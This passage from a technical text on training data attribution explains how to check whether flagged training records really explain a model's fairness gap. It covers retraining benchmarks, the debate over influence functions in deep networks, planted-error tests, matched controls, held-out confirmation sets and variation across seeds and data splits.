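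Neural networks make this harder, because a new random seed can change the model more than one missing record does. *LoRIF* (2026) reduced this noise by training 2,550 models. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on 1,024 text sequences and 50 more models, each missing a different one of 50 sequences. Within a seed, every run had the same starting weights and order of records. The researchers drew the 50 sequences at random before computing any scores, so the test covered ordinary records as well as top-ranked ones.

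The linear datamodeling score tests sets of records instead. *TRAK* (2023), the paper that introduced the attribution method of that name, also introduced this score. To apply it to a gap, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, each containing the same fraction of the records, such as half.
2. Train models on each subset with several seeds, and average their gaps to get $F(S_j)$.
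3. Add up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the records in each subset to get the prediction $G(S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i$. The scores must follow the convention that a positive score widens the gap when the record is present.
4. Rank the subsets by $G$ and by $F$, and compute the rank correlation. If $d_j$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks and there are no ties, the score is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

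Here is an invented example with four subsets:

| Subset | Predicted gap | Rank | Actual gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.19 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 4 | 0.22 | 4 |

Two subsets are each ranked one place off, so the score is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. It would still be 0.8 if the actual gaps were 0.180, 0.182, 0.181 and 0.183, although the predictions would then greatly exaggerate the differences. An analyst who wants to know how much a deletion will shrink the gap therefore also needs to plot predicted against actual values.

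Training noise pulls the score towards zero, even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out by how much. If $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and the analyst averages $R$ seeds per subset, an ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks from $\rho$ to

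$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

For an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimated median $\lambda$ was 3.43. This limits the correlation to at most 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with the usual five. For a text classifier, $\lambda$ was only 0.19, and the limit with five seeds was 0.98. A good method can therefore score low on a noisy task.

Vary and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much results differ between seeds on the same subset and subtracting that noise. Suppose two-seed averages have a variance of 10 across subsets, and single runs on the same subset have a variance of 8. Noise contributes $8/2 = 4$ of the 10, so the true variance is 6, and a correlation of 0.40 becomes $0.40 \times \sqrt{10/6} \approx 0.52$. With two seeds, they could reproduce the standard five-seed score using a fifth to a half of the usual retraining.

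Most published scores are averages over many test cases, but someone tracing a bias is usually trying to explain a single gap. Even if the predictions were worthless, the score for that gap would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{M-1}$, where $M$ is the number of subsets. That is 0.18 for 32 subsets and 0.10 for 101, so an analyst needs around a hundred subsets before a score of 0.3 is clearly better than chance.

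The score also misses the joint effects of records, because it adds up individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) compared this sum with the direct predictions of models that allow for joint effects. On a task with eight groups of training data, one such model's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the results of retraining, but its summed individual scores had a correlation of only 0.386. Random halves of the data also differ from the deletions an analyst would consider, such as all divorced women over 45, so it is worth retraining without a few dozen coherent groups too and checking the ranking on those.

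### The dispute over deep networks

By 2019 the evidence for influence functions on logistic regression was good. Besides the artificial groups described earlier, Koh and colleagues tested groups that arose naturally. One dataset contained pairs of sentences written by paid workers, and the predicted effects of removing each worker's sentences had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effects. In another, simple programmed rules supplied the labels. A rule's influence depended on how many records it labelled and not on how often it was right, so high influence is not a reliable sign of error. They left open whether their results would hold for neural networks.

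Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence scores often do not match the results of retraining. For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, they took the 40 most influential training images and compared the predicted effect of removing each with the effect of actual retraining. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. For LeNet, a network with 44,000 parameters, the correlation was 0.51 for that test image and 0.29 for one with a typical loss.

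The correlation also depended on training settings. On a small flower dataset, it was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights during training and 0.51 without one. In the smallest digit network, estimates were accurate for the most influential records but much worse for those around the 30th percentile, so a ranked list may be reliable at the top but arbitrary further down.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining was a reliable standard there. Training the finished model for two more passes, with no images removed, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, so continued training alone could hide the effect of removing one image. They suggested testing groups of records instead.

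In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) attributed more of the poor results to the tests. They repeated the flower experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of network size on accuracy. They also showed that two sets of predictions can have the same rank correlation with the real effects, about 0.85, even though only one follows them closely. These findings weaken the case against influence functions but don't show that they work, and the paper's own results on larger networks were still poor.

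The most useful explanation came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They split the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining usually starts from fresh weights, while influence functions describe small moves from the finished model. A neural network has many good solutions, and the two procedures can reach different ones.
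- Damping acts as a penalty for moving far from the current weights.
- Training usually stops early. Further training then changes the model even if no record is missing.
- The influence formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Approximate methods such as LiSSA add numerical error.

The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch in every network they tried. In those three cases the estimate is answering a different question from the one retraining answers. Bae and colleagues wrote the alternative question down as the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from the finished parameters $\theta^s$, it finds the parameters that minimise

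$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\ell(z_k,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, the second pushes the model to do worse on record $k$, and the third keeps the weights close to where they were. In effect, the model forgets one record while changing as little else as possible. On handwritten digits, with 20 randomly chosen deletions per network, influence estimates had these rank correlations with each standard:

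| Network | Retraining from fresh weights | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people expected, and that these estimates can still help find mislabelled records. This is less reassuring for someone tracing a bias, who would usually delete the suspect records and train a new model from scratch. The first column of the table shows that the estimates are no better than guesses at the effect of doing so. This matches the benchmark by Deng and colleagues, in which no method did better than chance at predicting the effect of removing a single record from a neural network's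 training data.

### Further training as the standard

Sometimes an analyst can't retrain a model from scratch because they downloaded it finished or bought it from a supplier. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that this case needs its own standard. The analyst can't measure what a record contributed during training, but can still measure how sensitive the final model is to that record by training the model further with and without it.

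Let $\theta^f$ be the final parameters, $\xi$ the random order of the records, and $\Delta\theta(D,\xi)$ the change in the parameters after further training on $D$. For the gap $G$, the standard is

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\!\left[G\big(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(D\setminus\{z_i\},\xi)\big) - G\big(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(D,\xi)\big)\right].$$

Subtracting the second term removes the effect of training for longer, which had confounded the ImageNet experiment. Averaging over $\xi$ removes the effect of the random record order. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 seeds, but most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20.

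Wei and colleagues compared eight gradient-based methods with this standard on four tabular datasets, one image dataset and one text dataset. One of the tabular datasets came from Folktables, newer census data that Ding and colleagues proposed as a replacement for Adult. The simplest method, which multiplies the gradient of a training record by the gradient of the test case, often matched further training best at first, but the match weakened as training continued. Influence functions kept their agreement better over longer training but never matched as closely as the simplest method did at its peak. Agreement was much lower for every method on images and text, and Wei and colleagues accept that the methods may not resemble further training at all on those two datasets.

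Training examples may also have contributed a lot to what a model first learnt, even if the finished model has low sensitivity to them. A model that learnt early to treat "husband" as a sign of high income may keep doing so after further training without some of the husbands' records. An analyst who plans to rebuild the model should check scores against retraining from scratch, while one who plans only to adjust the finished model should check them against further training.

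### Finding planted errors

Planting errors avoids this argument, because the analyst knows which records are wrong. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) took 5,842 handwritten fours and 5,949 nines and relabelled a random 20% of the nines as fours. They trained a small network on these images and scored each one by its average influence on the loss of the test images the network misclassified. At one threshold, they caught almost 90% of the false labels and flagged 0.40% of the correctly labelled images.

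Those rates correspond to about 1,070 of 1,190 false labels, with only about 42 false alarms among 10,600 correct ones, so about 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled. But the researchers could see which labels were false when they described that threshold, whereas in real use an analyst has to choose a cut-off without knowing this.

The second experiment used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and a network with 11 million parameters that predicted whether there was fluid around the lungs. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels to negative and computed the Hessian for the last layer only. Mislabelled scans still tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled scans had high scores too. For one misclassified scan shown in detail, three of the ten most harmful training scans were mislabelled.

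The paper treats three false labels among ten scans as better than chance because it takes 20% of the training labels to be false. Even at that rate, ten scans picked at random would include three or more false labels about a third of the time. The true rate was lower, because only positive labels had been changed. If half the scans were positive, 10% of all labels were false, and ten random scans would include three or more about 7% of the time. The evidence from that one scan is weak at either rate, and the overall difference in scores is better support. Deng and colleagues saw a similar decline when they planted false labels. Several methods found them almost perfectly with logistic regression on handwritten digits, but only TRAK did clearly better than chance with a deeper network on photographs.

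Random errors are also much easier to find than biased ones. Suppose 100 people have identical features and all deserve a positive label. If a random 20 have negative labels, logistic regression predicts a positive with probability 0.8. The gradient is then proportional to 0.8 for a false label and 0.2 for a true one, so the false labels stand out. If a prejudiced official instead gives 80 of them negative labels, the model predicts a positive with probability 0.2. The 20 correct labels now have the larger gradients and look like the errors. The same problem arises with the bank described earlier, which turned away almost every young applicant.

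A second problem is that the held-out labels can have the same bias as the training labels. Jørgensen and colleagues planted errors only in the training data, so a misclassified nine in the test set was evidence of a fault. In real data, the same officials have usually labelled both parts. A model that repeats their prejudice will then agree with the test labels, and its errors will not lead back to the biased records. Gopher's planted-poison test did not involve a biased labelling process either.

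An analyst can plant a more realistic error, for example by relabeling every high-earning woman in one occupation as a low earner in both the training and held-out data. The analyst then scores records by their effect on the statistical parity gap, which does not depend on held-out labels. Almost any low-income label on a woman's record tends to widen that gap, so the method passes only if it ranks the altered records above those of other women with low-income labels.

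### Comparing removal with matched controls

Even accurate scores and good results on planted errors do not establish that the flagged records explain the gap. To test that, the analyst removes those records, retrains, and compares the result with those from other deletions of the same size. Snel and Schulz provide a good example, although their subject is medicine, not fairness. They trained models to predict people's ages from brain scans or blood chemistry, using a pool of 40,000 people thought to be healthy. Such models tend to overestimate patients' ages. They measured this with Cohen's $d$, the difference between patients and matched healthy people in average excess age (predicted minus actual), divided by the standard deviation.

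They wanted to widen this difference by removing people with undiagnosed illness from the healthy pool, whereas a fairness analyst wants to narrow one, but the logic of the test is the same. They computed scores on half of the matched pairs and measured the effect of removal on the other half. Each figure is an average over ten seeds:

| Disease | $d$ with all records | 10% removed by score | 10% removed at random |
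|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.601 | 1.439 | 0.603 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.359 | 0.919 | 0.358 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.665 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 0.333 | 0.384 | 0.333 |

Random removal did almost nothing, so the improvement did not come from having less data. Both kinds of removal used the same people in each seed, which made small effects visible. For multiple sclerosis, $d$ varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15, but the difference between the two kinds of removal varied by only 0.03. Snel and Schulz recommend reporting that paired difference, along with a table of who was flagged. In the table for kidney disease, flagged people differed from the rest more in ethnicity than in any marker of heart or metabolic health, and the researchers could not tell whether this was a medical signal or a fairness problem.

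For a gap between groups, random removal is too weak a control. Deleting women with low incomes narrows a statistical parity gap almost regardless of which women they are, as in the fifteen-record example. A stricter control removes random records with the same mix of groups and labels. If the flagged set contains 300 high-earning men and 100 low-earning women, so does each control set. A third control keeps this mix but takes the records with the highest loss in each category, since many attribution scores partly measure how badly the model predicts a record. The results might look like this:

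| 400 records removed (invented figures) | Gap on the confirmation set |
|---|---|
| None | 0.190 |
| Random | 0.189 |
| Random, same groups and labels | 0.165 |
| Highest loss, same groups and labels | 0.160 |
| Highest attribution scores | 0.150 |

The attribution scores account for 0.010 of the 0.040 reduction in the gap relative to the random control. The mix of groups and labels accounts for 0.025, and choosing badly predicted records accounts for the remaining 0.005. Using only the random control would therefore overstate the scores' effect by a factor of four.

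Controls can be matched on more than group and label. *ReuScope* (2026), an audit of repeated images in a medical video dataset, compared removing neighbouring video frames with removing distant frames from the same video and class. It left out any category without enough distant frames to match. Similarly, if a pattern covers nearly all the high-earning women in a dataset, too few others remain to form a control. *ReuScope* used three control draws. Even if the flagged records were no different from the controls, removing them would have a larger effect than all three control removals about one time in four, compared with one time in twenty if there were nineteen draws.

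### Selection by chance

A search through thousands of patterns will find some that appear to work by chance. Suppose the held-out set has 100 people in each of two groups, so changing one person's decision moves the gap by one percentage point. Suppose also that deleting any pattern changes ten decisions, each independently as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. All ten changes will narrow the gap for an average of one in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns, so among 2,770 useless patterns, two or three should cut it by ten points.

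Gopher's results on German Credit fall in this range. The search examined that many candidates among three-condition patterns alone, and the top pattern on Pradhan and colleagues' list, women aged 45 or over, cut the gap by about 10.8 points. Chance probably doesn't explain all of that cut, because the patterns overlap and so aren't thousands of independent attempts, and because deleting these women's records also weakens the link between age and a good rating. But if the same people were used to guide the search and to measure the final gap, the reported cut is probably too large. Training used 800 of the 1,000 records, which leaves only 200 people for both the search and the final measurement.

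Retraining shows that the deletion shrinks the gap for those 200 people, but the analyst needs to know how it would affect the next 200, and retraining doesn't show that.

### A three-way split

The remedy is to keep some people back until the end:

1. Before computing any scores, divide the data into a training set, a selection set and a confirmation set, with the same proportions of each group and label. With Adult, the analyst can keep the usual training set and divide the 16,281 test records in half.
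2. Use the selection set to score records, search for patterns, and adjust settings such as damping and minimum support.
3. Choose one to three findings. Write down the records to remove, the metric, the controls, and the predicted change in the gap.
4. Retrain without the flagged records and without each control set, using the same seeds throughout.
5. Measure all the gaps on the confirmation set once. For three findings, require each to pass at a third of the usual 5% level.

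An analyst who looks at the confirmation set, dislikes the result and tries another pattern has turned it into a second selection set.

The confirmation set needs to be large enough to show a change. Because the same people appear before and after, only those whose decisions change add much uncertainty. If $c_m$ of $n_m$ men and $c_w$ of $n_w$ women receive a different decision, the standard error of the change in a statistical parity gap is roughly

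$$\sqrt{\frac{c_m}{n_m^2}+\frac{c_w}{n_w^2}}.$$

Suppose the confirmation set has 5,400 men and 2,700 women. After the deletion, 80 men lose a favourable prediction and 20 gain one, while 40 women gain one and 20 lose one. The gap falls by $60/5{,}400 + 20/2{,}700 = 0.0185$, with a margin of about 0.007 either way, so the improvement is real for this pair of models. With 50 men and 50 women, one changed decision would move the gap by 0.02, so no modest effect could be confirmed. For a dataset as small as German Credit, the analyst can repeat the whole procedure, including the search, over many splits, or present the finding as a lead to investigate.

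A simpler target may also work better for small groups. Snel and Schulz had only 84 patients with multiple sclerosis, and scoring by the plain difference in averages worked better on new people than scoring by Cohen's $d$, even though they reported $d$. Because $d$ also depends on the standard deviation, scores based on it fit more noise.

A confirmation set can't reveal a fault it shares with the training data. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that a random split tends to give the test data the same bias as the training data. If officials under-recorded women's incomes in both, a model that predicts women's true incomes will look wrong on the confirmation set. Detecting such a fault requires labels from another source, such as tax records.

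### Signs of a false success

The gap can close because the classifier has stopped making favourable predictions, as may happen when an analyst deletes every married person's record from Adult. If a deletion takes the rates in the opening example from 25% of men and 6% of women to 2% and 1%, the gap falls from 0.19 to 0.01, but the model is useless. The drop in accuracy may look modest. High earners make up about 24% of Adult, so a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone has no statistical parity gap and is right about 76% of the time, compared with 85% for an ordinary model. It is good practice to list the loss of accuracy beside each reduction in the gap, as Surve and Pradhan do, but the analyst should also list each group's rate of favourable predictions and true positive rate.

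Those rates also show levelling down. If men's rate falls from 25% to 12% and women's from 6% to 5%, the gap shrinks by almost two thirds, but women are slightly worse off. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on why the gap mattered, but readers can't tell that it happened if a report gives only the gap.

Comparing measurements can reveal other problems. If the gap shrinks by 0.08 on the selection set but only 0.01 on the confirmation set, this suggests that the search fitted the particular people in the selection set. If the statistical parity gap closes while the equal opportunity gap widens, the favourable predictions have gone to women whose true label is unfavourable. If the gap passes zero and grows in the other direction, too many records were deleted, and the analyst should try deleting half as many before drawing any conclusion about them.

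## Whether the findings survive a new random seed or data split

A confirmation set tests a deletion on new people. The list of records to delete still comes from one training run on one division of the data, and another run or division might give a different list. Three things can change it, and an analyst can vary each one separately:

| What changes | What stays the same | Cost of each repeat |
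|---|---|---|
| Training randomness (starting weights, order of records) | All the records | One training run |
| Which records are in the training set | The people on whom the analyst measures the gap | One training run |
| The people on whom the analyst measures the gap | The trained model | New scores, but no training |

A logistic regression trained to completion gives the same result for every seed, so only the last two rows matter for it.

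### How much scores vary between seeds

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image in four runs, then compared the scores between pairs of runs. TracIn, one of the methods they used, multiplies a training image's gradient by the test image's gradient at several points during training and adds up the results. Two lists that each picked 10% of the training images at random would overlap by 10%.

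| Method | Rank correlation, new starting weights | Top-10% overlap | Rank correlation, new record order | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 26% | 0.07 | 33% |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 56% | 0.95 | 79% |

The first row, leave-one-out retraining, matters most because it involves no approximation. K and Søgaard used the same starting weights with and without each record, yet the effects they measured under one seed barely predicted the effects under another. They recommend averaging scores over several trained models, which made the scores much more stable. Averaged TracIn scores were the best at finding planted records on both datasets.

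An average can still be mostly noise. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, therefore treat a record's effect as a random variable and test whether its mean differs from zero. They trained with ten seeds and kept the last five saved models from each, giving $T = 50$ models with the record and 50 without. If $\bar\tau$ is the mean difference in loss and $s^2$ is the variance of all 2,500 differences between a model with the record and a model without it, their test statistic has the size

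$$t = \frac{|\bar\tau|}{\sqrt{s^2/T^2}}.$$

For a two-layer network trained on 150 handwritten digits, the average p-value for leave-one-out effects was 0.331 when the starting weights varied and 0.025 when only the composition of the training batches varied. With 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, the averages were 0.692 and 0.487. A few pairs of training and test images had stable effects in most experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attributions only for those pairs.

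The p-values are at best approximate. A well-calibrated test gives an average p-value of 0.5 when no record has any effect, so 0.692 is too high. This is probably because the formula compares models from different seeds, which adds variation that cancels in comparisons between runs with the same seed. Dividing by $T^2$ makes the p-values too low, because it treats 100 models as if they supplied 2,500 independent observations.

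A paired test is simpler for a gap. The analyst trains with and without the suspect records under each of $R$ seeds, then computes $t$ by dividing the mean change in the gap by $s_d/\sqrt{R}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes. If ten seeds give a mean reduction of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.012, then $t = 0.010/0.0038 \approx 2.6$, which is above the 5% threshold of 2.26.

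Stable scores can also be wrong. On the digits, scores based on the angle between two gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, while the real effects they were meant to estimate had an average p-value of 0.331. None of the methods' average scores correlated with the average effect of retraining. A method that scored people by group and label alone would agree perfectly across seeds but provide no information about individual records.

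Nguyen and colleagues found that the effects of single training records varied more with the model's starting weights than with batch composition. However, Ganesh and colleagues found that the gap between groups varied mainly with the order of the records, and less with the starting weights. The two studies measured different quantities on training sets of very different sizes, so an analyst should vary both the starting weights and the record order.

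### Predicting the whole distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make the variation between runs part of what attribution has to predict. Let $P_D$ be the distribution of the gap over training runs on the full data, and $P_{D\setminus z_k}$ the distribution without record $k$. The record's distributional influence is

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z_k) = \Delta\big(P_D,\;P_{D\setminus z_k}\big),$$

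where $\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. It can be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which also reflects changes in shape.

Suppose a gap averages 0.19 over seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and removing one batch of records changes these figures to 0.18 and 0.01. The mean falls by only 0.01, but the variance falls by almost 90%, so the batch was responsible for most of the variation between seeds. If both distributions are normal, the Wasserstein distance between them is $\sqrt{0.01^2+0.02^2} \approx 0.022$.

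The method avoids retraining without each record by training several models on the full data and using gradients to estimate how the removal would shift each one. The analyst then compares the original values with the shifted ones. For a network trained on a table of samples of concrete, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the shifted values were closer than the original ones to those of models actually retrained on the reduced data. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, tracking a record's effect through a long enough training run gives the influence-function estimate, apart from movements along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require a single best set of parameters, and it suggests that influence functions describe a shift in the distribution of models, which would help explain why they predict individual retrainings so badly.

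Fixing the seed does not solve the problem. If training uses batches of a fixed size, deleting one record changes when later records appear, and small differences can grow until the network reaches a quite different solution. Nguyen and colleagues kept the order unchanged by giving the record zero weight in the loss instead of deleting it, which is good practice for any paired comparison. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that influence functions were better at selecting training data for image models when used distributionally than with a fixed seed. Kreer, Wu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, similarly replace estimates at one set of parameters with averages over a distribution.

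### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) argue in *F-INE* that average effects across training runs cannot settle which of two records matters more. In their example, deleting one record raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while deleting another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but someone who plans to retrain once would delete the first record, and someone who plans to train many models and keep the best would delete the second.

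Their alternative is to ask how easily an observer could tell from a model's behaviour whether a set of records was in its training data. The observer makes two kinds of error: reporting a removal that did not happen, with probability $\alpha$, and missing one that did, with probability $\beta$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the influence of the set is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta).$$

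When the gap is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both cases, $\mu$ is the absolute difference in means divided by that standard deviation. If removal lowers the average gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.03, then $\mu$ is 1. An observer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect the removal in only 26% of runs, compared with 91% if $\mu$ were 3.

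Estimating $\mu$ directly takes hundreds of trainings, so f-INE takes its samples from a single run:

1. After each pass through the data, compute how closely the test case's gradient matches the gradients of a random batch that includes the suspect records.
2. Do the same for a random batch that excludes them.
3. Subtract the values from a second, auxiliary model to remove trends common to all training.
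4. Try every threshold for separating the two lists of values, compute $\mu$ from the resulting error rates, and keep the value furthest from zero.

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 language model, after adding 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn that averages gradient similarities. Over three runs, the standard deviation of f-INE's scores, relative to their mean, was 64% lower than that of LESS's scores.

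That last figure probably makes f-INE look more consistent than it is. Keeping the most extreme value in step 4 pushes scores away from zero even for harmless records, and dividing by the resulting larger mean makes the relative variation look smaller. Comparing top-ranked lists avoids this problem, and on handwritten digits f-INE's lists agreed better between runs than those of influence functions, TRAK or TracIn. f-INE found mislabelled digits about as well as TracIn, so its advantage there was more in consistency than in accuracy. None of these tests measured a gap between groups.

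### Whether kinds of record are more stable than single records

If single scores are noisy, the average score for a kind of record might be more reliable. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, tested this on a tabular foundation model, a network that learns from many artificial tables and can then classify the rows of a new one. They trained it on 5,000 artificial tasks, each with a list of the mechanisms that generated it, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut. They scored each task by its effect on the model's performance across 22 real datasets, then measured the rank correlation between scores from different seeds and checkpoints.

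| Method | Agreement on single tasks | Agreement on mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The paper's introduction reports a slightly smaller rise for the comparison, from 0.82 to 0.86. Even the single-task figures are far above K and Søgaard's correlations for influence functions. K and Søgaard scored one image against another, whereas Bouadi and colleagues averaged over whole tasks and many real datasets. Some of their repeats may also have been checkpoints of the same run, which would resemble each other. A fairness gap is an average over many people too, so its scores may be steadier than those for a single prediction.

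The rise in agreement is some evidence for naming kinds of record. Averaging over random groups of tasks would reduce real differences and noise in the same proportion, so agreement would stay near 0.85. Tasks from the same mechanism must therefore have something in common.

But the rise is smaller than expected if each seed disturbed every task independently. In that case, averages over 500 tasks would agree at about 0.99, even if only 5% of the repeatable variation lay between mechanisms. The actual agreement of 0.91 suggests that a new seed shifts many tasks from one mechanism together, and grouping can't average out that shared shift.

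Individual scores also added information beyond the kind of record. Among tasks with a misleading shortcut, removing the highest-scoring ones changed the model's performance by 0.043, compared with 0.016 for the same number of randomly chosen shortcut tasks. Results for other mechanisms were mixed. An analyst can therefore reasonably report a kind of record as the finding and use individual scores to decide which examples to read first.

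Bouadi and colleagues knew the mechanisms in advance, whereas a system such as Gopher searches for its patterns. A search can return a different pattern on each run even if the average score of any fixed pattern hardly changes. The agreement of 0.91 therefore doesn't apply to patterns found by a search, which need a separate test.

### Changing the training records

Removing one training record can change predictions for people who seem unrelated to it. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) define the term as the chance that a person's prediction changes because one other person is in the training data. They trained a network with 200 hidden units on Adult, then removed a 39-year-old service worker who had left school after the 11th grade. The prediction for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree changed from high income, with 87% confidence, to low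 income. In total, 603 predictions changed, about 2% of the data. In a face-matching model trained on 13,000 photographs, removing one image changed 12% of predictions, while accuracy changed by less than 2%.

Black and Fredrikson kept the starting weights and other sources of randomness fixed. But if they deleted the row outright, the later batches would have changed too, so some of the 603 changes may have little to do with the man's own data.

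Changes on this scale can obscure a leave-one-out effect on the gap. If two thirds of the 603 people were men, as in Adult generally, and each person was equally likely to gain or lose a favourable prediction, the statistical parity gap would typically move by about 0.0017. An analyst who removed one record and saw the gap fall by 0.002 could not tell whether the record's content contributed to the fall.

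Redrawing the whole training and test split has larger effects. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four kinds of classifier to reduce the statistical parity gap between men and women, using ten random splits of Boston mortgage data. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.1 points against 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. On one split, however, it was the fairest of the four, with a gap of 6.7 points. On German Credit, logistic regression's gap averaged 9.2 points but fell to 0.8 on one split, so an analyst who used only that split would have found almost no gap to trace.

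Fairness results can be much more stable on larger datasets. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) found that fairness varied little across ten random splits of Adult for most of the bias-reduction methods it tested. Cooper and colleagues needed a very large number of runs to get stable error estimates on German Credit, and concluded that the dataset has too few records to generalise reliably. Gopher's most striking result, the 40 older women, comes from German Credit.

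### Changing the people on whom the gap is measured

Yao and Liu define a record's influence on fairness through the gap on a validation set, so the score depends on who is in that set. The analyst can estimate how much without training anything. Let $\tau_k(j)$ be the estimated effect of removing record $k$ on the smoothed decision for held-out person $j$. The record's score for the statistical parity gap is the average of $\tau_k(j)$ over men minus its average over women, and its standard error is

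$$\mathrm{SE}_k = \sqrt{\frac{s_{k,m}^2}{n_m}+\frac{s_{k,w}^2}{n_w}},$$

where $s_{k,m}^2$ and $s_{k,w}^2$ are the variances of the effects among the $n_m$ men and $n_w$ women. As with the gap itself, the smaller group usually supplies most of the uncertainty.

With very small groups, the scores become almost meaningless. If a validation set has two people from a group, the group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the scores reflect what influenced the predictions for those two people. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several repair methods for image classifiers on data where the misleading correlation also appeared in the validation set. They had too few minority images to choose reliably between models or settings. They note that earlier evaluations often used validation sets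 with plenty of minority examples, which makes the methods look more dependable than they would be in practice.

No published study appears to have directly tested whether fairness attributions pick out the same records on different splits. The FairShap and AIM studies averaged the gap after reweighting or deletion over 50 and five splits, respectively, but the average could be the same even if the attributions picked out different records on each split.

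The closest evidence comes from a language model that refuses harmful requests. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored 200 training examples on two sets of harmful requests with different proportions of refusals. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.862. The overlap between their top-50 lists works out to 40 shared examples, compared with the 12 or 13 that random lists would share. Scores from a third set, which included harmless requests, had lower correlations with the first two, between 0.63 and 0.72. The ranking depended on what the evaluation set contained, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would vary between two random samples from the same population.

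### A procedure for repeating the analysis

The procedure below takes 25 training runs to score the records, and another 40 to test one finding against one set of matched controls on the other four splits:

1. Set the confirmation set aside before anything else, and never redraw it.
2. Divide the remaining data into training and selection sets in five different ways, and train with five seeds on each. Vary both the starting weights and the record order.
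3. Score every training record in every run, and note how often each record's score has the same sign.
4. Compare the top-ranked lists from different runs, and report how many records they share next to the number expected by chance.
5. Take the finding from one split and apply it unchanged to the others. Remove the flagged records that fall in the new training set, or everyone who matches the pattern, and remove matched controls under the same seeds.
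6. Measure the final choice of deletion on the confirmation set once.

Spreading the 25 scoring runs over several splits is better than using 25 seeds on one. With $S$ splits and $R$ seeds on each, the variance of an average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{split}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{SR}.$$

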